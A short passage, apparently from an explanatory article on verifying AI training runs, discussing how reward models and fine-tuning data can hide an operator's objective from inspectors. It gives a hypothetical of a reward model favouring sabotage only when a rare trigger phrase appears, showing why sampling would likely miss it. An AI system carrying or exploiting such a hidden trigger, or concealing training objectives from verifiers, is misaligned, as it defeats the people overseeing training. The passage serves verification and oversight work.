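Many developers train a reward model on such ratings, and the reward code then does little more than run that model to get a score. The model's scoring criteria are spread over billions of weights, which inspectors can't read like a program. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would require the reward model to have its own verified training record. That record would let a verifier trace the model back to the ratings, but the verifier would still have to work out what the model learned from them.

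Inspectors could read answers from the run alongside their scores, which together are the most direct evidence of what the training favoured. This works well for common preferences but can easily miss rare ones. If a reward model favoured sabotage only when a particular phrase appeared, and the phrase appeared in one answer in 100,000, a random sample of 300 answers would have a 0.3 percent chance of containing the phrase.

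An operator can also keep its objective out of the reward code by choosing examples of the behaviour it wants and fine-tuning the model on them with the ordinary text-prediction loss. The code would look harmless, and every segment would pass a re-run. The record therefore has to include how the operator made and selected its training data, even if it did so months earlier on other chips.
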